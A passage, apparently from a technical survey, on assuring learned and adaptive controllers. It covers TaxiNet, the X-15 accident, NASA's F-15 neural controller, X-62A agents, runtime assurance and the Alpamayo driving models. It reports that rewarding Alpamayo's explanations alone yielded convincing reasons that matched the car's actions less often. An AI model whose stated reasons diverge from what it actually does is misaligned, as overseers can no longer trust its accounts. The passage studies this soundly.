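| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Chosen at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row is equivalent to using one table for all the pictures. It overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by nearly half. It is less misleading as an overall average, which would be 29% if half of all runs were bright throughout and half dark throughout. But an engineer who saw only the last row would not know that restricting the system to bright light would remove most of the danger.

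Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for light that changes unpredictably. Suppose that an aircraft starting a 20-step stretch within an allowed range of conditions has a risk of failure of at most ε, and ends the stretch within that range if it does not fail, whether the stretch is bright or dark. The risk over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever the order of bright and dark stretches. If ε is 1%, the risk over ten stretches is at most 9.6%. The bound covers only the conditions for which engineers have collected pictures, so low sun or a wet surface might need their own tables.

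### Conformal prediction and unfamiliar pictures

Another approach is to have the network report how uncertain it is. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works as follows:

1. Set aside calibration pictures with known positions that the network did not see in training.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true position.
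3. Sort the scores. With 99 pictures and a target of 90%, take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new picture, report every position whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every position that the network gives a probability of at least 0.2. For a picture scored as centre 0.55, left 0.30 and right 0.15, the set is "centre or left", and a cautious controller can choose an action that is safe in both positions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applied the method to a simulated taxiing task with 15 possible states, using 15% of its pictures for calibration.

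The guarantee assumes that the new picture comes from the same source as the 99 calibration pictures. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 90 of those are at or below the threshold. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, but the sets will be larger and less useful.

However, the 90% is an average over the calibration pictures. Suppose 80% of those pictures are bright, and the sets contain the true position for 98% of the bright pictures but only 58% of the dark ones. The average is 90%, but after sunset the coverage falls to 58%. The guarantee also applies to one picture at a time. To be 90% sure that 20 successive sets all contain the true position, without assuming that errors are independent, engineers would need 99.5% coverage for each picture, which makes the sets larger.

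A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to detect such a change in conditions, typically by measuring how much a picture differs from the training pictures and raising an alarm above some threshold. Engineers can choose the threshold so that, for example, only 5% of familiar pictures cause an alarm, and the same ranking argument guarantees that rate. No similar guarantee exists for detecting unfamiliar pictures, because nobody knows in advance what they will look like. Even a 5% rate is high for a camera that takes one picture a second, because it means a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

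Unfamiliar pictures are also not always the ones the network misreads. Fremont and colleagues found that adding a tyre mark to the runway had a negligible effect on TaxiNet, while the aircraft's shadow caused failures in clear, bright pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore checked each picture against rules extracted from the network itself, expecting the check to pass pictures the network was likely to read correctly. About 82.1% of the test pictures passed. If a picture fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures it stops or enters a safe state. The next case covers switching safely to a backup controller.

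The model gives each new picture a 17.9% chance of failing the check, regardless of earlier failures, so three failures in a row should happen only 0.6% of the time. But pictures taken moments apart are nearly identical, and a shadow that causes one to fail will probably cause the next to fail too. The system would then stop much more often than the model predicts.

### Checking whether the model still fits

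Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine a proof about a model with a check that the model fits the place where the system will operate. They replace each error rate in the model with a confidence interval, and a model checker finds the lowest probability of success for any error rates within those intervals. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates fall within the same intervals. The resulting guarantee gives a minimum probability that the system succeeds, along with the confidence that the model fits the new environment.

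The researchers tested the method on a simulated agent moving to a waypoint and on a car climbing a hill, not on TaxiNet. For the agent, the probability that the model fitted was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unchanged environments and zero in ten altered ones. The altered environments were easy cases, because the agent's success rate fell to about 50% even in the mildest. The researchers left out smaller changes, which they could not clearly classify. They also used the median over all states, so a good score is possible even if the model fits badly in nearly half of the states.

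The proved success rate depended heavily on how finely the researchers divided the agent's surroundings. It was 3.6% with squares one unit wide and 99.98% with squares half a unit wide. But finer divisions make the model larger and slower to check, which Peper and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

The intervals account for limited data but not for errors that share a cause. In the shadow example, suppose the error rates of 5% and 10% each came from 100 pictures. Their 95% confidence intervals extend up to 11.3% and 17.6%, which puts the two-step risk at 2.0% at most, half the true 4%. More pictures would narrow the intervals and bring that maximum closer to the incorrect estimate of 0.5%.

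### Proving some parts and testing the rest

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, built on Scenic, that combines evidence about separate parts of a system. Each part has a contract, which states what the part guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The evidence for a contract can be a computer-checked proof, a set of simulations or a stated assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification.

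One example is an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car in front with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The manufacturers guarantee the radar for wide enough vehicles and the laser for clear air, but nobody guarantees the camera. If the radar and laser are both accurate to within 1 metre, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. A camera reading that is off by more than 1 metre must be the highest or lowest of the three, so the median is one of the other two. If the camera is also accurate to within 1 metre, all three readings are. This proof covered 35% of the simulated scenes, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65%.

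Eight hours of simulation were enough to show with 99.8% confidence that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% from testing the system as a whole. For a drone flying along a wall, the proof covered 53% of scenes, and the lower bound on the success rate rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. This cut the upper bound on the drone's failure rate by about half, roughly what one would expect from concentrating the tests on the remaining 47%.

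ScenicProver avoids the mistake in the shadow example when it combines contracts. If two contracts each hold at least 99% of the time, it calculates that both hold together at least 98% of the time, which is true even if their failures share a cause. It does assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that an error in one set of tests does not make an error in another more likely. When a maker retrains one network, it has to renew only the evidence about that network, which helps with frequent updates.

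The results still depend on the manufacturers' guarantees and on the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. In the braking example, the simulated camera reports the true distance plus a little random noise, so the analysis uses no pictures. A similar contract for TaxiNet might guarantee an accurate position in daylight when no shadow is in view, but engineers would still need evidence that it holds for pictures from a real camera.

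## From the X-15 to the X-62A: flight controllers that adapt or learn

TaxiNet's testers could assume that the network stayed the same between retrainings, but an adaptive flight controller changes during the flight. Engineers have built such controllers since the 1950s because an aircraft responds to its controls very differently at different speeds and altitudes, and because damage can suddenly change its response.

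### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber dropped at 45,000 feet. Between 1959 and 1968 the three X-15s made 199 flights, reaching 6.7 times the speed of sound and a height of 67 miles.

A controller's gain is how strongly it reacts to an error. If the pilot asks the nose to rise at 5 degrees per second and it rises at 3, the error is 2 degrees per second, and a gain of 2 moves the control surface by 4 degrees. The effect of those 4 degrees depends on the dynamic pressure, which grows with the density of the air and the square of the speed. At the top of an X-15 flight, the control surfaces had almost no effect, and the pilot steered with small rockets. In dense air, a high gain could make the aircraft overcorrect one way and then the other.

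Pilots selected the gains themselves on two of the aircraft. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive system called the MH-96, whose rule Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed. The MH-96 filtered its own commands to pick out oscillations at about half a cycle per second, where its designers expected instability to appear, and calculated

y = |filtered command| − threshold

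The MH-96 controller on the X-15-3 cut the gain when the oscillation exceeded the threshold and raised it otherwise, which kept the gain as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as good as the other two X-15s or better, especially during re-entry, and its designers did not need a table of gains for every speed and height. But the rule kept the aircraft close to instability by design, and engineers knew that the MH-96 tended to go into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, near its maximum gain.

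### How far the investigators blamed it

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 to 266,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, sets out the flight second by second. A minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading. Ground controllers, who had no display of the heading, told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

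Adams came out of the spin upside down, in a dive at 4.7 times the speed of sound. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, he still had a good chance of landing. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, swinging the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The loads passed 15 g as the air thickened, and the aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, killing him.

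The accident board concluded that the MH-96 had caused the break-up. It attributed the loss of heading to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. Its two main recommendations were a heading display in the control room and vertigo tests for pilots, and neither concerned adaptive control.

NASA re-examined the accident decades later. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, called it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi and his co-authors put more of the blame on the organisation. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment, and ground control did not abort the flight when it saw clear signs of malfunction. They list the MH-96's known limit cycle as a contributing factor, along with a design that let its failure interfere with the pilot's control.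 Adams was also supposed to switch the MH-96 off when he took direct control of the rockets. The evidence suggests he forgot, and switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

On this evidence, the adaptive controller destroyed the aircraft but did not start the emergency. Dydek and colleagues give a different account. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface and reproduced the drift, the spin and the limit cycle, but not the recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight, and they claim that it would have flown every X-15 mission safely. That claim goes well beyond the simulation, because the 80% loss is a guess at what the disturbance did, and a simple automatic controller replaced the pilot, which ruled out any misreading of the instruments.

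### A controller with one parameter

The modern controller comes with a proof of stability. The simplest version of such a proof needs only one unknown number. Suppose a deviation x in the aircraft's motion changes at the rate

ẋ = θx + u

where u is the control input and θ is a constant that the designers do not know. If θ is positive, the deviation grows unless the controller acts. The designers want x to follow a reference model

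ẋₘ = −kxₘ + r

where r is the pilot's command and k is positive. The controller uses an estimate of θ, written θ̂:

u = −θ̂x − kx + r

The tracking error is e = x − xₘ. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

ė = −ke − (θ̂ − θ)x

The controller updates its estimate at the rate γex, where γ sets the speed of learning. To prove stability, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that cannot be negative and never rises, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Here it is

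V = ½e² + (θ̂ − θ)²/2γ

Its rate of change is

eė + (θ̂ − θ)ex = −ke² − (θ̂ − θ)ex + (θ̂ − θ)ex = −ke²

The designers chose the update so that the terms containing the unknown θ cancel. V never rises, so neither the tracking error nor the error in the estimate can grow without limit. V also cannot fall below zero, so the integral of ke² over all time is at most the starting value of V. If the command is bounded, e's rate of change is bounded too, and because the integral is finite, e must shrink to zero.

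The estimate need not reach the true value, because the rate −ke² is zero whenever the tracking error is zero, however wrong θ̂ is. In an example with θ = 2, k = 1, γ = 1 and no command, the estimate starts at 0 and a gust pushes x from 0 to 1. With z = θ̂ − 1, the equations become ẋ = −zx and ż = x², so x² + z² keeps the value it has just after the gust, 1 + 1 = 2. When x has died away, z is √2 and the estimate settles at 2.41, not the true value of 2. After a gust of size 3 instead, the tracking error also vanishes, but the estimate settles at 4.16.

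The estimate does converge if the command varies the aircraft's motion enough to determine θ. This condition is called persistent excitation, and steady cruising does not meet it.

The proof also assumes that no new disturbance arrives. In the example, every further gust of size 1 adds 1 to z², so after 100 gusts the estimate is 11.05 and still rising. This is harmless in the model, where any high gain is stable. But if the control acts 0.2 seconds late, a fixed controller on this aircraft is stable only if its total gain, θ̂ + k, is below about 6.6. The total gain is 3.4 after one gust, which is safe, but 12 after 100 gusts, which makes the aircraft oscillate more and more widely.

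### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues published the best-known example of this problem in 1985, in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Their designer believes that the system to be controlled is

2/(s + 1)

In this notation, s stands for the rate of change, and the formula describes a system that settles at twice its input with a time constant of one second. The real system has an extra factor,

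229/(s² + 30s + 229)

For slow signals, this factor adds little more than a lag of 30/229, or about 0.13, seconds. The reference model, 3/(s + 3), is three times faster than the system alone. If the designer's model were exact, a feedback gain of 1 would achieve that speed.

A fixed gain of 1 would work on the real system too. With feedback gain K, its behaviour depends on the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0

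By a standard test for cubics, the system is stable as long as 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458K, so K can rise to 17. At that limit the system oscillates at √259 = 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second.

Rohrs and colleagues gave the adaptive controller the command 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t). At that frequency the real system's output lags its input by 180 degrees, but the reference model's lags by only 79 degrees. No setting of the two adjustable gains can remove the mismatch, so the controller never stops adjusting them. In the simulation, the feedback gain rose past the limit and the system became unstable. A steady command with a small oscillating disturbance in the measurements had the same effect more slowly.

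One objection to the first simulation is that nobody should command a system at a frequency where the model is known to be wrong. The objection is weaker against the second simulation, because designers do not choose the disturbances. The usual remedies are to stop learning when the error is small or to limit how far the parameters can change. NASA used both on its F-15.

### NASA's F-15, 2006

In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe flights by a modified F-15 with canards (small extra wings) beside its engine inlets. A conventional controller made the aircraft follow a reference model, and three neural networks added corrections in roll, pitch and yaw. The networks' weights changed in flight to reduce the remaining error. The system was meant to help a pilot land a badly damaged aircraft, even if the computer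 had no information about the damage.

The team simulated two kinds of damage. One altered the canards' response so that the aircraft became less stable. The other froze the left half of the horizontal tail, either at its current position or at 2 or 4 degrees from it. Two pilots then flew in formation and tracked a turning aircraft through a gun sight.

The flights left out much of what real damage might involve. The team dropped supersonic flight because of design difficulties and limited resources, and evaluated the adaptation at only one speed and altitude. It excluded larger tail failures because switching back to the ordinary controller would have jolted the aircraft too much. An unusual combination of control-surface positions can overload the structure, so the team planned only manoeuvres with predicted loads below 70% of the design limit. A program that calculated these loads was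 too big for the flight computer, so engineers monitored its results from the ground.

The networks ran as experimental software on a computer with no duplicate, so the team also restricted their output. Errors inside a "dead zone" did not change the weights, and the weights had limits. A monitor called a floating limiter let the networks' commands move freely inside a narrow window. The window could drift slowly, which allowed a large, gradual correction for a frozen tail. If a command stayed at the window's edge for too long or crossed a fixed outer boundary, the research system switched off.

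The table shows ratings from the gun-sight task with the networks off and then on. Lower ratings are better, and Pilot B's ratings are for pitch only.

| Simulated damage | Pilot | Getting on target | Tendency to oscillate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less stable aircraft | A | 4 → 3 | 2 → 1 |
| Tail frozen in place | A | 5 → 3 | 2 → 3 |
| Tail frozen in place | B | 4 → 3 | 2 → 5 |
| Tail frozen 2° away | B | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
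| Tail frozen 4° away | A | 5 → 4 | 4 → 4 |

The last column covers pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion and reinforce it instead of stopping it. Two pilots are too few for firm conclusions, and Pilot A rated the same failure 6 on one flight and 3 on the next, with the networks off both times. Burken, Hanson and colleagues still interpret the results much as the table suggests, reporting in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the networks showed promise when the aircraft was less stable, gave little or no improvement with a frozen surface, and were prone to pilot-induced oscillation.

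The real aircraft was also more stable than the simulation had predicted, so the networks had less to correct. The networks did no harm when no damage was simulated, and sensor noise did not disrupt their learning. However, Bomben and colleagues found that the brief errors in an abrupt manoeuvre, such as a full-stick roll, tended to drive the weights towards high gain, which could cause a limit cycle. The gusts in the one-parameter example raise the gain in a similar way. Bomben and colleagues thought that the amount of tuning the design needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

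### Why the evidence expires

A test of an adaptive controller evaluates it with the weights it had at the time. In one formation flight with a frozen tail, Pilot A noticed that the F-15 handled much better after the first 30 seconds, and the recorded weights had changed by then. A rating based on those 30 seconds would not have applied to the controller later in the flight. Similarly, each network proof in the ACAS Xu case covers one exact set of weights.

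Repeating the test doesn't solve this, because the weights depend on everything the aircraft has done since learning began. As with adaptive stress testing, a tester would have to restore the starting weights before each run. Even a controller with only ten weights, each with ten distinguishable values, would have ten billion possible starting points. Before some F-15 tasks, pilots flew a short manoeuvre to train the networks. With the tail frozen 4 degrees away, this improved Pilot A's rating for getting on target from 4 to 3, but with the tail at 2 degrees the rating worsened from 3 to 5.

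An adaptive controller also changes the data it learns from. While it holds the aircraft steady, its measurements contain almost no information about how the aircraft would respond to a hard manoeuvre. Its estimate of that response can therefore be badly wrong during hours of smooth flight that look like good evidence. When a human is also flying, the pilot and the controller both learn. Slides by Bosworth, the F-15 project's chief engineer, describe an "interesting interaction between pilot adaptation and system adaptation". The pilot learns to cancel an unwanted roll while the networks learn to remove it, so a recording of either one shows how it responded to the other at that stage of learning.

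Limits on the weights keep some of the evidence valid, because they allow proofs over a range of weights, as described in the ACAS Xu case. The range is hard to cover by testing, since twenty weights, each with an upper and a lower limit, have about a million combinations of extremes. Even checking every combination as a fixed controller would not be enough, because a system can be stable at every fixed setting and unstable while moving between them.

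### Machine-learned agents on the X-62A

The controllers in the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, were learned agents that engineers retrained or reprogrammed between flights. The agents flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first flights to December 2022.

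In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second.

By then the programme had made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. According to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says engineers could switch algorithms aboard the aircraft in minutes.

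Some changes came directly from flying. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, which supplied agents, reports that pilots found one agent too aggressive as it closed in for a gunshot. The pilots suggested tying its closing speed to its distance from the target, and engineers added this to its training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately.

The programme reported no violations of its training rules in 21 flights. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a violation is still about 14% per flight, and that figure assumes that all the versions count as one system. The test school's commandant said in the same announcement that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learned agents for flight-critical systems. A later case covers how regulators treat systems that change.

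The safety argument therefore relied on parts of the aircraft that stayed the same. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent, though they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also had "safety trips", which monitor more than 200 limits to keep it within a safe operating range. The Air Current reports that the Air Force first proved these trips in the late 1990s and left them unchanged when it upgraded the X-62A for machine learning in 2022.

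### Runtime assurance

Such a guard is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor watches a complex controller and can switch control to a safe backup. The original form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The complex controller flies the aircraft until the aircraft is about to enter a state from which the backup could not recover. The monitor then switches control to the backup.

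ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, sets out this arrangement. Developers apply strict assurance to the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, so that safety does not depend on trusting the complex function. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that developers design the safety mechanism separately from the main controller, which they can then design mainly for performance.

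Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second towards flat ground. The backup takes 0.5 seconds to act and can then accelerate the aircraft upwards at 40 m/s². The aircraft loses 50 × 0.5 = 25 metres during the delay and another 50²/(2 × 40) = 31 metres while the backup stops the descent. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at a height of at least 56 metres.

This assumes that the aircraft descends at a constant speed during the delay. If the main controller could accelerate the aircraft downwards at 10 m/s² in that half-second, the aircraft would lose 26 metres and reach 55 metres per second, and the recovery would need 64 metres in all. The calculation is like the one for safe following distance in the Uber case, but with height instead of distance along the road.

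The US Air Force has used the idea on F-16s since 2014 in its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The system repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which gives an upward acceleration of about 40 m/s² after subtracting 1 g for gravity. It waits until the last moment because pilots flying low on purpose would not tolerate frequent interruptions.

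A monitor can check the current state against a set of safe states calculated in advance, or it can simulate the backup from the current state, as the ground collision system does. Simulating avoids storing a large set but requires more computation in flight.

When a developer changes the main controller every day but leaves the monitor and backup unchanged, much of the evidence about the monitor and backup still applies. But the risk also depends on how often the main controller triggers the backup. If the backup fails once in 1,000 uses, a controller that triggers it once in 100 flights causes an average of one accident per 100,000 flights. A new controller that triggers it on every flight causes one per 1,000, and may also trigger it in states that nobody tested.

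### Control barrier functions

A sudden switch is disruptive, so some systems change the controller's commands only as much as safety requires. One method uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. The rule is that h may not fall faster than

ḣ ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall does too. After time t, h is at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

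For the descending aircraft, let y be the height, v the rate of descent and u the upward acceleration, with a maximum of 40. Ignoring the delay, a suitable function is the height left over after the hardest possible recovery:

h = y − v²/80

Since v falls at the rate u, h changes at the rate −v + vu/40, and the rule becomes

u ≥ 40 × (1 − αh/v)

With α = 1 per second and v = 50, at 81 metres, where h is 50, the filter only requires the aircraft to stop accelerating downwards. At 56 metres it requires 20 m/s² upwards, and at 31 metres the full 40. If the main controller's command already exceeds the minimum, the filter does not change it. A filter for a real aircraft would also have to allow for the height lost during the delay.

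*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a control barrier function filter in simulation, on a model of the X-62A flown by a neural network trained through reinforcement learning. The filter kept the aircraft clear of other traffic and out of forbidden airspace.

Flight tests followed in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a filter of this kind on the X-62A passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. The filter smoothly blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. This is good evidence that the method works on a real fighter, but the main controller was a human, and a learned agent could find combinations of commands that a test pilot would not try.

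### The X-62A up to 2026

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that two further programmes were to build on the lessons of ACE. DARPA's AI Reinforcements would study combat between several aircraft with incomplete information, and the Air Force's VENOM would put autonomy software on more F-16s. The paper noted that the X-62A did not yet use real sensors.

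That changed in April 2026, when an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet in a series of flights called HAVE HEAT. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the developer's own account, reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, after three months of integration and ground tests. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* adds that a human safety pilot was aboard.

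EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that a parallel test series tried a third-party agent and stricter safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The next upgrade will add a radar, more computing power and data links. Live sensors make the tests more realistic but give the agents noisier data, and a guard that relied on the same data would be affected by the same errors.

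### Where a backup does not help

Sensing errors weaken any switching rule. If the aircraft in the example is really descending at 55 metres per second when its sensors report 50, it needs 65 metres instead of 56. An error of 10 metres in the measured height would add another 10 metres. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs, covered in the TaxiNet case, can warn of some kinds of bad data but miss others. On the X-15, the computer that supplied flight data failed at high altitude, and Adams had no reliable substitute. A monitor that used data from that computer would also have been unreliable.

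Designers can add a margin, but a larger one causes more nuisance switching, in which the backup takes over when nothing is wrong. The F-15's floating limiter caused no nuisance switching in normal flying, but it disengaged the system a few times when pilots flew aggressively. Noise can also make a monitor switch back and forth near its threshold. A common remedy is to hand control back only once the aircraft is well clear, for example above 100 metres and no longer descending.

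The backup must also be able to fly the aircraft in its current condition. If damage cuts the available upward acceleration from 40 to 30 m/s², an aircraft that starts its recovery at 56 metres hits the ground at 25 metres per second. Adaptive control is most useful after damage, which is also when a backup designed for an intact aircraft is least reliable. For this reason the F-15 team kept its simulated tail failures small enough for the ordinary controller to take over.

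Some situations have no safe state to switch to. Engineers had no recommended technique for getting an X-15 out of a spin. A drone inspecting a mine cannot count on GPS to guide it out if it loses its signal, so in one of the projects that Farrell and colleagues describe, the team had to build and check an autonomous return flight, itself a substantial piece of autonomy. Bomben and colleagues point out that a fighter damaged in combat may need to continue its mission to survive, and a backup that levels the wings and flies straight would make it an easy target.

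## Driving models that state reasons for their manoeuvres

A safety pilot or a car's operator could judge better when to take over if the controller displayed its next manoeuvre and the reason for it. Alpamayo, a family of open driving models from NVIDIA, produces both. The model takes in camera video and the car's recent motion, writes a sentence or two such as "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers", and plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. How far anyone can rely on the stated reason depends on whether it influenced the path.

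### Reasons written after the fact

The drivers in Alpamayo's training data did not supply the reasons. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on the first version, annotators worked them out from video of human driving:

1. Choose a clip in which the driver makes a clear decision, and find the moment about half a second before the car responds.
2. Watch only the two seconds before that moment, and list whatever could have influenced the driver, such as a pedestrian or a red light.
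3. Watch the next six seconds, and pick the driver's decision from a fixed list of seven for speed and eight for steering.
4. Write a sentence that links the decision to items on the list.

The order matters because an annotator who had already seen the whole clip might attribute the braking to something that happened after it. The finished set has 700,000 clips. NVIDIA used vision-language models such as GPT-5 to write labels in bulk, and wanted people to verify about a tenth of the labels. GPT-5 also graded a sample of the labels, and its grades matched those of human checkers 92% of the time.

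Even a label that passes this check is inferred from footage and may not give the driver's actual reason. A driver who slows for a pedestrian can look the same on video as one who slows because he thinks he has missed his turning.

### Rewarding agreement between reason and action

Alpamayo first learned to imitate the labelled clips. NVIDIA then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several pairs of reason and path for each scene and three scores decide which pairs to encourage:

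- Another AI model grades the reason from 0 to 5 against the reference label.
- A program breaks the path into simple motions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". It gives 1 if these match the behaviour the reason describes, in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
- The path loses points for straying from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerky motion.

Training gives more weight to pairs that score above the average for their scene. A pair with total reward r gets a weight proportional to exp(β(r − average)), so a larger β shifts more of the weight to the highest-scoring pairs. With β = 1, three pairs from one scene with rewards of 5, 4 and 3 get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight.

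*Alpamayo-R1* reports what each reward did to a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Grade of reasons | Agreement with action | Average distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
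| All three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding good explanations alone made them more convincing, but the car did what they described less often. That should worry anyone who plans to judge a car by its explanations.

Adding the reward for agreement fixed that, at least by the rule used in training. But the rule compares only the manoeuvre, so if the stated reason is "slow down for the pedestrian" and the car slows because of a parked van beside her, the pair still scores 1.

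Training with reasons seemed to improve the driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on paths alone. In 75 simulated scenes, the car left the road in 11% instead of 17%, and came too close to other traffic in 3% instead of 4%, a difference of about one scene.

### Newer versions

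NVIDIA's product summary *LLM Info*, last updated in August 2026, lists three generations of Alpamayo in eight months. Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 have 10 billion parameters, and Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion. Across the three generations, a simulator score based on the distance driven between incidents rose from 0.73 to 1.37 and then 1.50, although the last increase is within the stated uncertainty.

On unfamiliar scenes, the grade for reasons rose only from 0.414 for Alpamayo 1.5 to 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502. The grade therefore measures the quality of the commentary, which a model can write well without driving the car.

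These models run in data centres, where developers use them to train smaller models for cars. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller model with 2 billion parameters, in November. It writes a reason only when necessary, which saves computing time. In the first version, writing the reason took 70 of the 99 milliseconds between receiving an image and producing a path. NVIDIA also released AlpaJudge, a model calibrated against human judgement that grades reasons and can supply the reward in training. A month later, NVIDIA (2026) extended Alpamayo to robot navigation.

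### What an explanation is for

An engineer looking for faults before release needs leads to follow up, and many of them can be wrong as long as they take little effort to check. An accident investigator needs a true account of one event, because a plausible but false one could lead the maker to repair the wrong part. An operator needs a warning that arrives in time and is right often enough to act on.

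NVIDIA presents Alpamayo's reasons as useful for the first two purposes. They are supposed to make decisions auditable and help diagnose whether a failure lay in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. Writing reasons only when needed would make them less useful for this. In Tempe, the software did not treat the woman as a hazard until it was nearly too late. A model that similarly misjudged a scene as routine might leave no reason for an investigator to read.

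Reading is also slow. At four words a second, a 15-word sentence takes nearly four seconds, more than half the time that Alpamayo's planned path covers.

### Highlighted pixels

Before controllers could write sentences, researchers explained them with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a decision. The simplest kind calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Such a map can mislead even when the controller is very simple. Suppose braking is min(1, 2p), where p is the brightness of one pixel. At p = 1 the brakes are fully on and a slight change in p makes no difference, so the map doesn't highlight the pixel, even though setting p to 0 would release the brakes completely.

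Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed everything it had learned. The maps from some methods, including plain gradients, changed as a result, but those from others, such as guided backpropagation, barely did. The maps that barely changed mostly traced the edges of objects, which look like a sensible explanation whatever the network has learned.

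A map that passes this check can still lead researchers to a false explanation. In the video game Breakout, researchers had seen maps highlight the area around a tunnel through the wall of bricks and concluded that the agent was aiming for the tunnel. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, moved the tunnel by mirroring the bricks, and the highlighting did not reliably move with it. They recommended using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

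Saliency maps are therefore suitable for finding faults before release but too weak as evidence for an accident report. For example, a map might have drawn attention to the aircraft's shadow in TaxiNet's pictures, but Fremont and colleagues established the shadow's effect by switching shadows off.

### Copying a controller into a tree

Policy extraction replaces the network with a simpler controller that imitates it. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which copies a network into a decision tree. VIPER lets the current tree control the system, asks the network what it would have done in each state the tree reached, and trains a new tree on the answers. It gives each state s the weight

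V(s) − min Q(s, a)

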